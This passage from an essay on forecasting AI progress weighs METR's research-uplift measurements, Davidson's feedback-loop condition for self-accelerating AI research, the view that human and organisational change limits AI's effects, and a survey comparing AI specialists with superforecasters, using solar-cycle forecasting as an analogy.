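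After METR's assessment, the forecasters reran their model and kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" became February 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and all the forecasters now consider 2027 likely. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

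Choudhuri's group similarly corrected its solar model by resetting it to the observed polar field, and its forecast of Cycle 24 was almost exact. But instruments had measured that field for decades, while the figure of 1.7 combines two rough estimates. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With the same 80% share, an acceleration of 1.4 would imply a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. The agreement among the forecasters' methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from the same few months of data, much of it from Anthropic.

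The best argument that AI speeds up its own progress is that its effect on research has begun to appear in measurements. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers were randomly assigned one of two AI models and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, and it measured people's work rather than the progress of AI as a whole. That progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so a 1.8-fold gain in labour would normally speed it up by less.

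Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose that a 1% rise in AI capability raises labour by a%, a 1% rise in labour raises effort by b%, and a 1% rise in cumulative effort raises capability by c%. With a fixed supply of computing power, progress keeps accelerating only if

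a × b × c > 1

For example, if a is 1.5 and c is 1.2, progress accelerates when b is 0.6 but not when b is 0.5. Recent evidence has raised Davidson's estimate of a considerably and of c somewhat. He is less sure about b, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. He therefore greatly changed his estimate of when AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that progress will then accelerate into superintelligence.

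Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, is more sceptical about the last step. METR studied the automation of AI research, and an AI that excels at that might still lack the data to master other fields. The assessment contains no evidence on this point, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who expected progress to stall there.

### The limits set by people and organisations

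Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they can accept much of what the other two camps say about benchmarks. Unlike those camps, they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find ways to shorten them.

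They also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's November tests support this view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is easier to apply in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

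The solar record gives some support for forecasting a quantity separately from its effects. Capella's trouble in 2022, for example, depended on the design of its satellites as well as on the Sun. In AI, too, a correct forecast of a benchmark score may be of little use for predicting effects on jobs or medicine.

The position is harder to score than the others because its main theses contain no dates or numbers. Of the evidence so far, revenue fits it least well. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the figure in the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, so customers have not been slow to pay. But buying a tool is easier than reorganising work around it, so LEAP's 2030 forecasts of work hours and self-driving taxis will be a better test.

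METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have looked for evidence that would bring the camps' forecasts closer together. Soon after the release of GPT-5, they asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. High scores on day-long tasks with a set goal would not have changed either group's forecasts much, because many of the forecasters already expected them.

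In the same exercise, the groups continued to disagree about AI's effects. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the specialists' was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become ten times as fast. The sample was small and METR treats the results as only suggestive, but they imply that a successful month-long research project could settle much of the disagreement about self-acceleration without settling the one about effects.
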